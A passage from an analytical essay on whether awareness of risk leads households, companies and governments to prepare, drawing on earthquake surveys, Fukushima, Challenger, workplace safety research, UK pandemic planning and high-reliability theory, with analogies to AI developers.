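The 100 households with barriers and the 100 without both have an average rating of 5. The researcher would conclude that perceived risk is unrelated to preparation, although it was the main reason people prepared. If barriers lowered the ratings by three points, more worried households would seem less likely to prepare.

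Surveys can also overstate how much perceived risk leads people to prepare. Finnis describes a study in which people who had taken fewer precautions against earthquakes tended to underestimate the likely damage, perhaps because they coped with the threat by denying it. If failing to prepare makes people play down the danger, a survey will show a link between perceived risk and preparation even where perceived risk has no effect on what people do.

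The near-zero correlation in Tainan is therefore poor evidence that perceived risk doesn't matter. The size of the bias depends on what a survey asks. A bracket makes a bookcase less dangerous but doesn't change the chance of an earthquake, so people who have fitted one should lower their estimate of being injured but not their estimate of an earthquake happening. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by asking about the risk first and returning later to see who has prepared. They can also ask how much danger people would be in if they had taken no precautions.

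### What happens when researchers raise perceived risk

Experiments deal with the problem more directly, because the researcher decides who gets the alarming message and compares them with a similar group. In 2014 Paschal Sheeran, Peter Harris and Tracy Epton pooled such experiments, mostly on health. Raising people's sense of risk strengthened their intentions by 0.31 standard deviations on average and changed their behaviour by 0.23. If half of the comparison group acted, an effect of 0.23 would mean that about 59% of the people who got the message did.

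That effect is modest, but the experiments show that it is causal, which the surveys could not. The effects were larger when the experiment also persuaded people that a response would work and that they could carry it out, as protection motivation theory predicts. However, Sheeran and colleagues included only experiments that had succeeded in raising people's sense of risk. Many public campaigns don't do this, so the average campaign probably has a smaller effect.

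A newspaper supplement in the San Francisco Bay Area shows what a campaign might achieve when it combines a warning with instructions. In September 1990, less than a year after the Loma Prieta earthquake, local papers carried 24 colour pages on the next big one. The supplement gave a 67% chance of a major earthquake within 30 years, and near the front it explained how to prepare. The 1992 survey, which 806 households completed, asked people what they had done before and after receiving it. Finnis reports these results:

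| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stored emergency equipment | 50% | 81% |
| Stockpiled food and water | 44% | 75% |
| Strapped the water heater | 37% | 52% |
| Bolted the house to its foundation | 19% | 24% |
| Braced the walls | 9% | 12% |

Many more people took cheap, easy measures than did structural work. But people were recalling their own behaviour more than a year later, there was no comparison group, and memories of a real earthquake may have prompted much of the preparation.

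Practical help may lead people to prepare without alarming them further. Ni and colleagues describe a "Fix-it" workshop that Helene Joffe and colleagues ran to help people prepare their homes. Participants were better prepared three and twelve months later.

### From households to companies

The distinction between threat and coping appraisal should also apply to AI developers, since their leaders have to judge whether a safeguard would work and whether they could implement it. A researcher who asks chief executives only whether they believe in catastrophic risk would miss coping appraisal, which was more strongly linked to action than threat appraisal was in Tainan.

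These effect sizes do not apply to AI developers. Most of the experiments tested individuals deciding about their own health, whereas a company needs several people with different beliefs and budgets to agree, so hazardous industries are a closer comparison. Residents of Kagoshima also both enjoy the benefits of living beside the Sakurajima volcano and sweep up its ash. Strangers could bear most of the harm from a developer's model, so a company may find it easier than a household to accept the risk for its benefits.

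Households and AI developers also lack the means to prepare for different reasons. A poor family may be unable to pay to bolt its house to the foundation, although builders know how to do it. A large developer can afford the engineers, but the safeguard it needs may not have been invented. However, a developer can decline to release a dangerous model, whereas a household cannot stop a volcano. A developer that doubts whether a filter works therefore still has a way to act on the risk, and the doubt doesn't justify doing nothing.

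Reverse causation could mislead anyone who surveys AI developers. A company that has spent a year strengthening its safeguards may rate its model as low-risk because of that work, while a careless competitor may give the same rating because it never looked for risks. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask each company how dangerous its model would be without safeguards and how dangerous it is with them.

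## Have hazardous industries acted on dangers they knew about?

Unlike a household beside a volcano, a company that runs a dangerous plant employs engineers, can borrow money, and is legally obliged to keep the plant safe. Japan's nuclear operators had all these advantages on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake caused a tsunami that hit several plants on the same coast. Three reactors melted down at Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant. TEPCO had calculated three years earlier that a tsunami of 15.7 metres could reach the plant, but had built nothing to stop one. Tohoku Electric's Onagawa plant, which was closer to the epicentre, shut down safely.

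### Three plants on one coast

The table also includes a third plant, Tokai Daini, further south. Each operator measures heights from its own reference level, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| | Fukushima Daiichi, reactors 1–4 | Onagawa | Tokai Daini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | TEPCO | Tohoku Electric | Japan Atomic Power |
| Ground under the main buildings | 10 m | 14.8 m (13.8 m after the earthquake lowered the coast) | About 8 m |
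| Highest tsunami the operator had calculated | 15.7 m (2008) | 13.6 m (2002) | 12.2 m (2008) |
| Tsunami in March 2011 | 11.5–15.5 m | About 13 m | About 5 m |
| Result | Three meltdowns | Safe shutdown | Safe shutdown |

Tohoku Electric chose the height of its Onagawa nuclear plant around 1970, when it estimated the largest likely tsunami at only about 3 metres. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, had pressed for high ground because of old records of a tsunami in 869. In the 1960s, TEPCO had instead cut the bluff at Fukushima Daiichi from more than 30 metres down to 10, partly to set the reactors on firm rock and partly to avoid pumping seawater as far uphill.

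The comparison between the two plants is imperfect. Tohoku Electric chose Onagawa's elevation before construction, when extra height was fairly cheap, whereas TEPCO in 2008 would have had to protect a working plant. The coast around Onagawa also had a worse history of tsunamis. And by 2008 Tohoku Electric was no more willing than TEPCO to act on new evidence. According to a Tokyo High Court judgment of June 2025, published by the Courts of Japan, Tohoku Electric's representative supported TEPCO's plan to wait during the operators' discussions that year. Earlier managers' decision to build on higher ground saved Onagawa, with less than a metre to spare.

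Japan Atomic Power is a closer comparison for TEPCO because it faced the same evidence in the same year. In August 2008 its executives agreed to work on defences. Some of its staff asked why TEPCO was putting the problem off, but the company went along with TEPCO's approach in its reports to the regulator. By September 2009 it had raised an embankment at Tokai Daini and fitted flood doors and shutters, which the High Court thought inadequate as waterproofing.

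The 2011 tsunami was too low at Tokai to test this work. A separate wall around the seawater pumps did help, and two of the three emergency generators kept running. The company had raised that wall because of the local prefecture's tsunami estimate. This operator acted on what it knew, but its job was easier than TEPCO's. It made the embankment from mud left over from other groundworks, while TEPCO's engineers were discussing a wall 10 metres high.

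### What TEPCO's managers knew

In July 2002 the Japanese government's earthquake research headquarters concluded that a large tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima, where none was on record. It estimated the chance of one within 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and 6% for any particular stretch. It later graded its confidence in both the location and the probability as C, on a scale from A to D. Seismologists surveyed in 2004 were divided, giving an average weight of 0.6 to the view that such an earthquake could happen anywhere in the zone and 0.4 to the view that it would not happen off Fukushima.

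TEPCO had to recheck its plants against new earthquake guidelines, and in early 2008 a subsidiary applied the assessment to Fukushima Daiichi. It took a model of the earthquake that had devastated the coast further north in 1896, moved it south and calculated a water height of 15.707 metres at one end of the site. That was 5.7 metres above the ground on which reactors 1 to 4 stood. Their emergency power equipment was on the ground floors and in the basements, with no flood protection.

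On 10 June 2008 TEPCO's civil engineers spent over an hour and a half explaining this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. According to the High Court, the figure startled everyone who had not seen it before. The engineers said that TEPCO would need a 10-metre wall on ground 10 metres above sea level, or a lower wall behind an offshore breakwater. They conceded that the government's assessment gave no clear grounds for its view, but argued that TEPCO could not ignore it because specialists who favoured it would be reviewing the plant's safety report.

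Muto asked for more work, and at the end of July he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the question, which would take about three years. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, heard about the plan in early August. In February 2009, a manager mentioned at a meeting with TEPCO's chairman and president that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible. Nobody asked him why they thought so. Takekuro asked about the situation at the Onagawa and Tokai plants, and a colleague told him that Onagawa had been built on high ground.

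Muto said he was waiting because the science was uncertain, which it was. But TEPCO's engineers gave another reason in a paper they wrote for the other operators that summer. They conceded that no seismological data could refute the assessment, and warned that accepting it would raise the expected water level so far that TEPCO could not build the defences quickly. The June briefing had also included the point that showing the results to outside experts carried a risk. A government committee of inquiry reported in December 2011 that managers had expected a breakwater to cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years.

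*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found a habit of "strategic overlooking" of "uncomfortable knowledge" in the way Japan governed nuclear power before 2011. TEPCO's conduct in the summer of 2008 fits that description well. Without declaring the number wrong, the company asked the civil engineers' society to examine the government assessment behind it, and kept running the plant as before.

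### The inquiries and the courts

A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in July 2012 that the Fukushima nuclear accident was man-made and that the plant's operator, TEPCO, and its regulators should have prevented it. TEPCO later admitted it had worried that new safety measures would make the public think the existing ones were inadequate.

The courts have disagreed. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, or 97 billion US dollars (Fortune, 2022). In March 2025 the Supreme Court of Japan (2025) upheld the acquittal of Muto and Takekuro of criminal negligence. It accepted the lower courts' finding that the 2002 assessment did not show a realistic possibility of a tsunami above the 10-metre ground. Three months later the Tokyo High Court overturned the order to pay, and the shareholders who had brought the case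 appealed.

The High Court reasoned that if the executives could foresee the tsunami clearly enough to have a duty to act, they had to shut down the plant, because building a wall while the reactors ran would leave people in danger for years. TEPCO's two Fukushima plants produced the equivalent of about 23% of the electricity used in its area, and fuel for replacement power stations cost more than ten times as much per unit. In the court's view, only strong evidence could justify a shutdown, and an assessment graded C was not strong enough.

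The argument makes sense as a test of who should pay damages, but it is an odd guide to running a plant because the only options it considers are closing the plant and doing nothing. It leaves out cheaper precautions, such as moving a spare generator uphill. Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, also objects that the warning did reach the executives, who then looked for other expert opinions that would justify a delay and save money.

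Acting on TEPCO's tsunami calculation might not have prevented the Fukushima accident. In June 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for the accident, by three votes to one according to the industry association JAIF. The majority thought that a seawall designed for the tsunami TEPCO had calculated would probably have failed against the real one, which was larger and came from a different direction.

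In a separate opinion attached to the Supreme Court's 2025 decision, Justice Koichi Kusano argued that the accident might also have been avoided if TEPCO had promptly reported the 15.7-metre figure to the regulator in 2008. TEPCO reported it only on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. After an earlier report, the government might have ordered TEPCO to build defences. The reactors had to stop for inspection at least every 13 months, and under such an order they could not have restarted until the defences were finished, so they might have been idle when the tsunami came. Kusano admitted that the government might not have given the order. Still, TEPCO could have told the regulator without resolving the seismology or building a wall.

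### Challenger and the O-rings

TEPCO's managers were warned of an event that nobody had seen at their site, but NASA had physical evidence of the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The shuttle's booster rockets were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Starting with the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers sometimes found scorched or eroded rings in boosters recovered from the sea. In December 1982 NASA classed the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, because it could no longer count on the second ring as a back-up.

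In January 1985 a space shuttle took off with its booster joints at about 53 °F (12 °C). It was the coldest launch until then, and more soot got past the first O-ring seal than on any earlier flight. In July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned his managers that a joint failure could kill people.

The forecast for the night of 27 January 1986 was well below freezing. In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch below 53 °F. NASA's managers replied that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75 °F, so the data did not show that cold was the cause. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster programme, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. While Thiokol's team conferred off the line, a senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put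 on his management hat. Four managers then reversed the advice over the engineers' objections.

The engineers had better evidence than they presented. As the presidential commission on the accident pointed out, the discussion had concentrated on flights with damaged rings. There were seven of those, at temperatures from 53 °F to 75 °F, with no obvious pattern. The undamaged flights make the pattern visible:

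| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65 °F (18 °C) | 4 | 0 |
| 65 °F or above | 3 | 16 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is 35 in 8,855, or about 1 in 250. That overstates the evidence a little, because the 65 °F cutoff was easy to choose after seeing the data. But the joint that failed was probably below freezing, far colder than any flight in the table.

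### Was the launch a mistake or a gamble?

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes a process she called the normalisation of deviance. She had set out to study misconduct at NASA, but after years in the archives she concluded that she had not found it. Engineers found O-ring damage that the design did not allow for, analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk under NASA's own rules. The next flight's safe return seemed to confirm the analysis. Engineers then treated damage of that size as normal, and only worse damage would alarm them. By 1986, people who wanted to stop a launch over the O-rings had to explain why that flight was different from all the others.

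Boisjoly took the harsher view, which many people still hold, that the managers understood the danger and gambled because the launch was already late. NASA had placed a formal launch constraint on the joint in July 1985, and Mulloy waived it for every flight that followed. Thiokol was negotiating a new booster contract with NASA at the time. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the approval.

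Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, heard managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer to 1 in 100. He could not tell whether the managers believed their own number or only said it to outsiders.

A deliberate gamble would have been strange, since a short delay would have done NASA far less harm than losing a shuttle and its crew. Vaughan's account also explains the years before 1986 better, because the engineers had repeatedly judged the joint fit to fly. It is less convincing about the evening before the launch. By then the engineers had said plainly that the shuttle should not launch, and the managers wanted proof that it would fail instead of the usual proof that it was safe.

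The remedy depends on which account is right. Penalties may deter a manager who knows he is gambling, but they will do little to deter one who believes the joint is safe. An AI developer could form a similar belief about its filter. If users have bypassed the filter after every release and nothing terrible has followed, staff may come to regard its failures as normal, even though each new model can do more harm than the last.

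### The trouble with learning from disasters

TEPCO and NASA both had warnings on file, but people study these cases because they ended badly. Suppose an industry receives 1,000 credible warnings and acts on 900, and five of the 100 it ignores lead to disasters. Investigators will find an ignored warning behind all five. If the industry acts on only 100 warnings, the same rate produces 45 disasters, and investigators will again find an ignored warning every time. Disaster reports can therefore show how a company comes to neglect a known danger, but not how often companies do so.

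The press is selective in a similar way. In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* covered the fallout from a scandal over tampering with earthquake data in Japan. An operator that checks its data honestly and strengthens a wall seldom makes headlines. Onagawa's extra height is well known because a tsunami happened to arrive that was just low enough for the plant to survive. If no large tsunami had come for another thousand years, that height might have looked like a waste of money.

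In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer describes the routine handling of hazards that disaster reports leave out. Refinery staff place each hazard on a grid by how likely it is in a year and how much harm it would do. Competent American oil and gas companies tolerate a fairly serious hazard only while they schedule the repair, and may shut a plant if they can't reduce a worse one. The engineer adds in a footnote that companies try everything else first, "often including motivated reasoning". MIRI campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI, and the essay is meant to make AI companies look reckless by comparison. It offers one insider's impression and no count of how many hazards companies fixed.

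### What safety knowledge does for workers

Surveys of ordinary workplaces largely avoid this selection problem, because researchers question workers whether or not anything has gone wrong. In 2009 Michael Christian and colleagues pooled about 90 such studies. Workers who knew more about safety behaved more safely, with a correlation of about 0.6, and the correlation for motivation was slightly lower. Safety climate, meaning workers' sense of how much their managers care about safety, had a correlation of about 0.5 with safe behaviour. It was the best predictor of accidents, with a correlation of about −0.4 when researchers averaged a work group's views.

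A correlation of 0.6 is far higher than the near-zero link between perceived risk and preparation in the Tainan survey, partly because the researchers asked about different things. A widely used questionnaire by Andrew Neal and Mark Griffin asks workers whether they know how to do their job safely and how to use the safety equipment. Workers who say yes are reporting a skill, and hardly anything about whether the plant is dangerous. Their answers are closer to a measure of self-efficacy, which was associated with preparation in Tainan. Workers also usually rated both their own knowledge and their own behaviour, so those who rate themselves generously will have pushed the correlation up.

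In 2011, Jennifer Nahrgang and colleagues combined 203 samples covering more than 186,000 workers and looked at working conditions as well as knowledge. Hazardous and demanding work was associated with burnout, and burnt-out workers behaved less safely and had more accidents. A worker who knows the correct procedure may still skip it at the end of a double shift. Supportive workplaces had more engaged workers and better safety. Of the resources studied, support from managers and colleagues was the most consistent predictor of these outcomes across industries. In 2019, Lixin Jiang and colleagues pooled 120 samples and again found safer behaviour and fewer accidents where the safety climate was better.

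Most of these studies cannot establish whether the safety climate or the injuries came first. In 2010 Jeremy Beus and colleagues separated studies that measured injuries before safety climate from those that measured them afterwards. Past injuries predicted a company's safety climate better than its climate predicted later injuries, perhaps because workers who have seen a colleague hurt reasonably conclude that the managers don't care about safety.

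Randomised trials of training avoid that problem when measuring the effects of knowledge. Lynda Robson and colleagues reviewed 22 such trials in 2012 and found strong evidence that safety training changes how workers behave, but not enough evidence to say whether it reduces injuries. Training can teach a roofer to clip on his harness, but he can still fall if his employer has not replaced a rotten anchor point.

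### Why the boardroom is different

No comparable set of studies measures what directors know about a catastrophic hazard and then what they spend on it. The evidence that knowledge predicts workers' conduct better than it predicts boards' investment is therefore indirect. The claim is still probably right, because the two kinds of decision differ in ways that should matter.

The roofer can clip on his harness in seconds, at almost no cost, and he is the one who will fall if he doesn't. Muto had to weigh a wall costing tens of billions of yen against a tsunami that might not come in his lifetime. He could not approve the wall alone, the science was disputed, and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Better knowledge of the hazard would have settled the scientific dispute but left the other obstacles in place. It might even have strengthened the temptation to doubt the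 evidence, since the engineers' number was unwelcome because of what it would oblige TEPCO to do.

A 2017 study by Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel, which compared injury rates at American companies with their profits, fits this explanation. Injury rates were roughly 5% to 15% higher at companies that had just met or barely beaten stock analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that had missed them or beaten them comfortably. Managers straining to reach a target probably cut safety spending or push staff to work faster, and they are unlikely to know less about workplace dangers than other managers. However, the study covers everyday injuries, and it cannot rule out every other difference between the companies as a cause.

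The rate of everyday injuries can also be a poor guide to catastrophic risk. An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people in March 2005. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker found that BP had taken its declining rate of personal injuries as a sign that the whole refinery was getting safer. Workers had become better at avoiding falls and burns while the equipment that contained flammable liquids was deteriorating. Preventing falls depended largely on what workers knew and did each day, but only BP's managers could approve the money the equipment needed.

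## Does awareness help organisations prepare for surprises?

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the British government ranked a flu pandemic as the most serious civil emergency facing the country. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index, an international ranking, placed the United Kingdom second in the world for pandemic preparedness. Five months later the government ordered people to stay at home, which went far beyond anything in its pandemic strategy. Unlike TEPCO, which had put off acting on a danger it knew about, Britain had planned for a flu pandemic for years, but the pandemic it faced was caused by a coronavirus.

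### Two kinds of surprise

*Don't Design for Threats, Design for Surprise* credits the distinction between situational and fundamental surprise to Zvi Lanir, who studied the attack on Israel that began the Yom Kippur War of 1973. A situational surprise is a known kind of event whose timing or size is unexpected. A fundamental surprise shows that people's basic understanding was wrong. *Rethinking Resilience Analytics* (Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson, 2019) illustrates the difference with a lottery. A woman who buys a ticket and wins is surprised, but she knew it could happen. If she wins without buying a ticket, she has misunderstood how the lottery works.

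Warnings of a situational surprise are easy to act on. For example, a hospital that expects a bad winter can hire more nurses. Warning people of a fundamental surprise is harder, because they don't know what to look for and may dismiss the evidence when it arrives. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that computer models have the same weakness. A model can adjust to unexpected data, but it takes a person to notice when the model is measuring the wrong thing.

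Covid-19 was a mixture of the two. A new coronavirus was a known kind of event. Coronaviruses had already caused two deadly outbreaks since 2002, SARS and MERS, and in 2018 the World Health Organization added "Disease X", an unknown future infection, to its list of research priorities. The response was the more fundamental surprise. George Osborne, Britain's finance minister from 2010 to 2016, told the official Covid-19 inquiry that, as far as he knew, no western treasury had planned for a whole population staying at home for months.

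### Planning for the wrong pandemic

The inquiry's *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) concluded that the UK had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials described each type of emergency with a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", and in 2019 two of the types were infectious diseases. Pandemic influenza killed 820,000 people in its scenario, while a new infectious disease killed only 200, because officials had modelled it on the SARS outbreak of 2002–03. Neither covered a new disease other than influenza that spread through the whole population. By 2023 more than 200,000 people in the UK had died with Covid-19 on their death certificates.

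Because of this gap, the government planned contact tracing only for the small scenario, and nobody prepared a system that could trace millions of people. The large scenario had its own strategy, published in 2011, which assumed that the country almost certainly could not contain a new flu virus and didn't mention trying to suppress it. In that scenario, half the population would fall ill and up to 2.5% of them would die, which is up to 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. Being well prepared meant being able to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks.

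Exercise Cygnus tested the UK's pandemic plans in October 2016. Over three days, about 950 people from government, the health service and local emergency planning rehearsed the seventh week of a severe flu pandemic. The virus would have spread throughout the country by then, so the exercise could not test whether early action would have stopped it. It exposed problems that mattered in 2020, such as the lack of spare capacity in social care. But by 2019 the follow-up work was two years behind schedule, according to The Week's *Brexit, Matt Hancock and black swans*, and preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal delayed it further.

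Officials had also rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In February 2016, Exercise Alice tested the response to MERS spreading in England, and participants asked for more work on quarantine and self-isolation. Those were the right measures to study for 2020, but the exercise had little influence on the pandemic strategy because officials expected that kind of disease to kill about 200 people.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that planning to cope with mass illness instead of preventing it was a bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. Hancock had a motive to blame a strategy he had inherited, and he had left it unchanged for 18 months. But he is probably right, because a flu virus as deadly as the one in the plan could have killed hundreds of thousands of people even if everyone had followed the plan perfectly.

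Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments, said the unit didn't have the capacity to plan for many different pandemics. Influenza was a sensible priority, and Hallett agrees that it remains the greatest pandemic risk. But planners don't need a separate plan for every virus. Hallett recommends varying a disease's characteristics, such as how it spreads and how often it kills, and working out what each version would require.

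Larkfield, the invented chatbot company, could make a similar mistake. If it worried only about biological weapons, its engineers might build an excellent filter for questions about viruses, but nobody would have practised withdrawing the model in case it proved dangerous in some other way.

### What the preparedness ranking predicted

The Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, based largely on published laws, plans and reports. The United States came first with 83.5 and the UK second with 77.9. The average was 40.2. The index found that no country was fully prepared. It did not forecast deaths, but if the scores measured useful preparation, high-scoring countries should have lost fewer people than similar countries with low scores.

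Early comparisons did not find that countries rated as better prepared reported fewer COVID-19 deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' index scores with the deaths per million they had reported by 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, so countries with higher scores tended to report slightly more deaths. For the Joint External Evaluation, another measure of preparedness, the correlation was 0.37.

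But reported deaths depend on how completely a country counts them. Suppose Covid-19 kills 1,000 people per million in one country, which detects 90% of the deaths, and 2,000 per million in another, which detects 25%. The first will report 900 deaths per million and the second only 500, so the country that did better will look worse. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* cites an estimate that true Covid-19 deaths worldwide were at least three times the reported number, and links better preparedness to more complete data.

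Researchers can partly avoid the problem by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* examined excess deaths in the first wave that official Covid-19 figures did not explain. Of the index's components, the score for detecting disease predicted these deaths most consistently. Age also distorts the comparison, because many high-scoring countries are rich and have older populations, and Covid-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

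*The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compares only major European Union countries and the UK, which are more alike in age and record-keeping. Countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52), but the link had vanished by the end of 2020 and reversed by July 2021 (−0.55). The first wave hit parts of western Europe hardest, while later waves devastated eastern countries that mostly had lower scores. Some of the reversal may therefore reflect when the virus arrived and how many people accepted vaccines, so it doesn't prove that preparation eventually helped.

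In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths to account for undercounting. They adjusted these estimates for the age of each country's population and took national income into account. Countries with higher scores then had lower mortality. However, the result did not hold with estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, so it depends on how researchers estimate unrecorded deaths.

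The scores probably contain some information about a country's capacity, but little about whether its leaders will use that capacity or whether its plan suits the disease that arrives. On the second point, Hallett says the UK was prepared to carry out the 2011 strategy, which the government virtually abandoned when Covid-19 came.

### Fantasy documents

The British strategy failed because it rested on a wrong assumption, but some plans would fail even if the event they describe happened. The sociologist Lee Clarke, in *Mission Improbable*, calls these "fantasy documents". They reassure the public, and the organisation itself, that someone is in control.

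The table draws on *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke, 1989). The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska's Prince William Sound on 24 March 1989. Alyeska, a company representing seven oil firms, was responsible for the immediate response. Its plan included a scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill, close to the size of the actual spill.

| | Alyeska's scenario | What happened |
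|---|---|---|
| Size of spill | 200,000 barrels | About 260,000 barrels |
| Weather | Winds of 5 knots, waves under 2 feet | Calm at first, then winds of 70 miles per hour by the third day |
| Floating barriers and skimmers | On site within 5 hours | Full emergency crew arrived after at least 14 hours, and barriers surrounded the ship 21 hours later |
| Chemicals to break up the oil | Presumably on site within 9 to 17 hours | 4,000 gallons in stock, when nearly 500,000 were needed |
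| Oil | Half recovered at sea, 5% left in the environment | Almost 1,100 miles of shoreline oiled within two weeks |

Alyeska's barge could not leave at once because workers had unloaded its barriers. But a faster response would probably not have saved the coast, since Clarke doubted any amount of equipment could have contained a spill that large. The plan also relied on a dozen or more organisations communicating perfectly. Nobody with official responsibility protected the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay, so local fishermen pooled their money, bought barriers from as far away as Japan and protected it themselves.

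Clarke thought the oil companies' greed was only part of the explanation. State regulators had insisted on the large scenario over Alyeska's objections and then approved two pages of detail that assumed perfect weather. According to a statement in the Alaska Legislature's records defending the reviewers, they knew that even a 4,000-barrel spill would bring oil ashore in ideal conditions, and the plan warned of much worse damage from a catastrophic one. If so, at least some officials approved the plan knowing it could not protect the coast from a large spill, perhaps because they thought one too unlikely to matter.

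The industry's plans were still poor 21 years later, when an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and released nearly five million barrels of oil into the Gulf of Mexico. BP's regional response plan, a 600-page file according to Denison's *Another BP leak* (2010), listed walruses among the Gulf's sensitive wildlife. According to the campaign group PEER, it also gave a Japanese shopping site as the web address of an equipment supplier and did not cover tracking oil beneath the surface. SEJ's *Lawmakers Attack Plans Oil Companies Had in Place* recounts that one small Texas contractor had written the plans of five oil companies. Three of those plans listed the phone number of a scientist who had died in 2005.

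The mention of walruses is embarrassing, but it doesn't prove that the plan would fail. A better test is whether the organisation has the equipment and staff its plan requires and has tried the plan in bad conditions. Sometimes there is no plan to test. From 2008 to 2019, British risk assessments repeatedly stated that the health department had a national plan for SARS. Hallett's inquiry asked for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed.

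### High-reliability organisations and normal accidents

Some organisations seem to handle surprises well. In the 1980s researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, which had few disasters considering how often something could go wrong. They called these high-reliability organisations. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised how such organisations work in five principles:

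| Principle | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Staff report small errors and treat them as signs of a larger problem |
| Reluctance to simplify | They look for several explanations and welcome people who disagree |
| Sensitivity to operations | Managers keep track of what is happening at the front line, not just of the plan |
| Commitment to resilience | Staff train to contain errors and recover from them, because some will get through |
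| Deference to expertise | In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem decides, whatever their rank |

On the carrier Carl Vinson, for example, a sailor reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day the officers commended the sailor at a ceremony, even though his carelessness had interrupted the flights. Seeing a sailor commended for such a report encourages the crew to report other mistakes, whatever they are.

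The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine interactive complexity, where parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see, with tight coupling, where a problem in one part spreads quickly to others. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, several small faults together misled trained operators. A valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they reduced the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

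According to Perrow, organisations can't solve this by reorganising. Complex systems need staff on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tightly coupled ones need central control so that everyone reacts quickly in the same way. Adding safety devices may not help either, because each one makes the system more complex. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, by Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where in 1966 a piece of metal installed as an extra safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused part of the core to melt. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

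Researchers who study high-reliability organisations reply that a shared culture can provide the central control. Managers can let people who have trained in the same way act on their own and still expect them to act together. These researchers also recommend backup systems, realistic simulations and learning from near misses, as Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) explains.

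Dulac and colleagues criticise both sides. They argue that the reliable organisations had easier problems than the ones Perrow studied. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart, which gives them time to correct mistakes, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. Safety is also much easier to put first when it is the organisation's main purpose, as it is for air traffic control, than at most companies, which exist to sell something. But they also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because engineers can often remove a hazard or simplify a design instead of adding another safety device.

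### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The limits of safety* (1993), compared the two theories using the history of American nuclear weapons. These weapons should have been a strong case for high-reliability theory, because the armed forces had money, discipline, backup systems and strong reasons to avoid an accidental war. Perrow's theory still predicted dangerous accidents, because the system was complex and fast.

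Sagan searched formerly classified archives and found many close calls involving nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and triggered a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons, believing that war had started. An officer drove onto the runway and signalled them to stop.

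In another case, a backup created a new danger. In the 1960s the United States kept a bomber in the air near its early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report if a Soviet attack destroyed the base. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles away with four nuclear weapons on board. If it had hit the radar, commanders might have lost contact with both the base and the bomber, which could have looked exactly like an attack.

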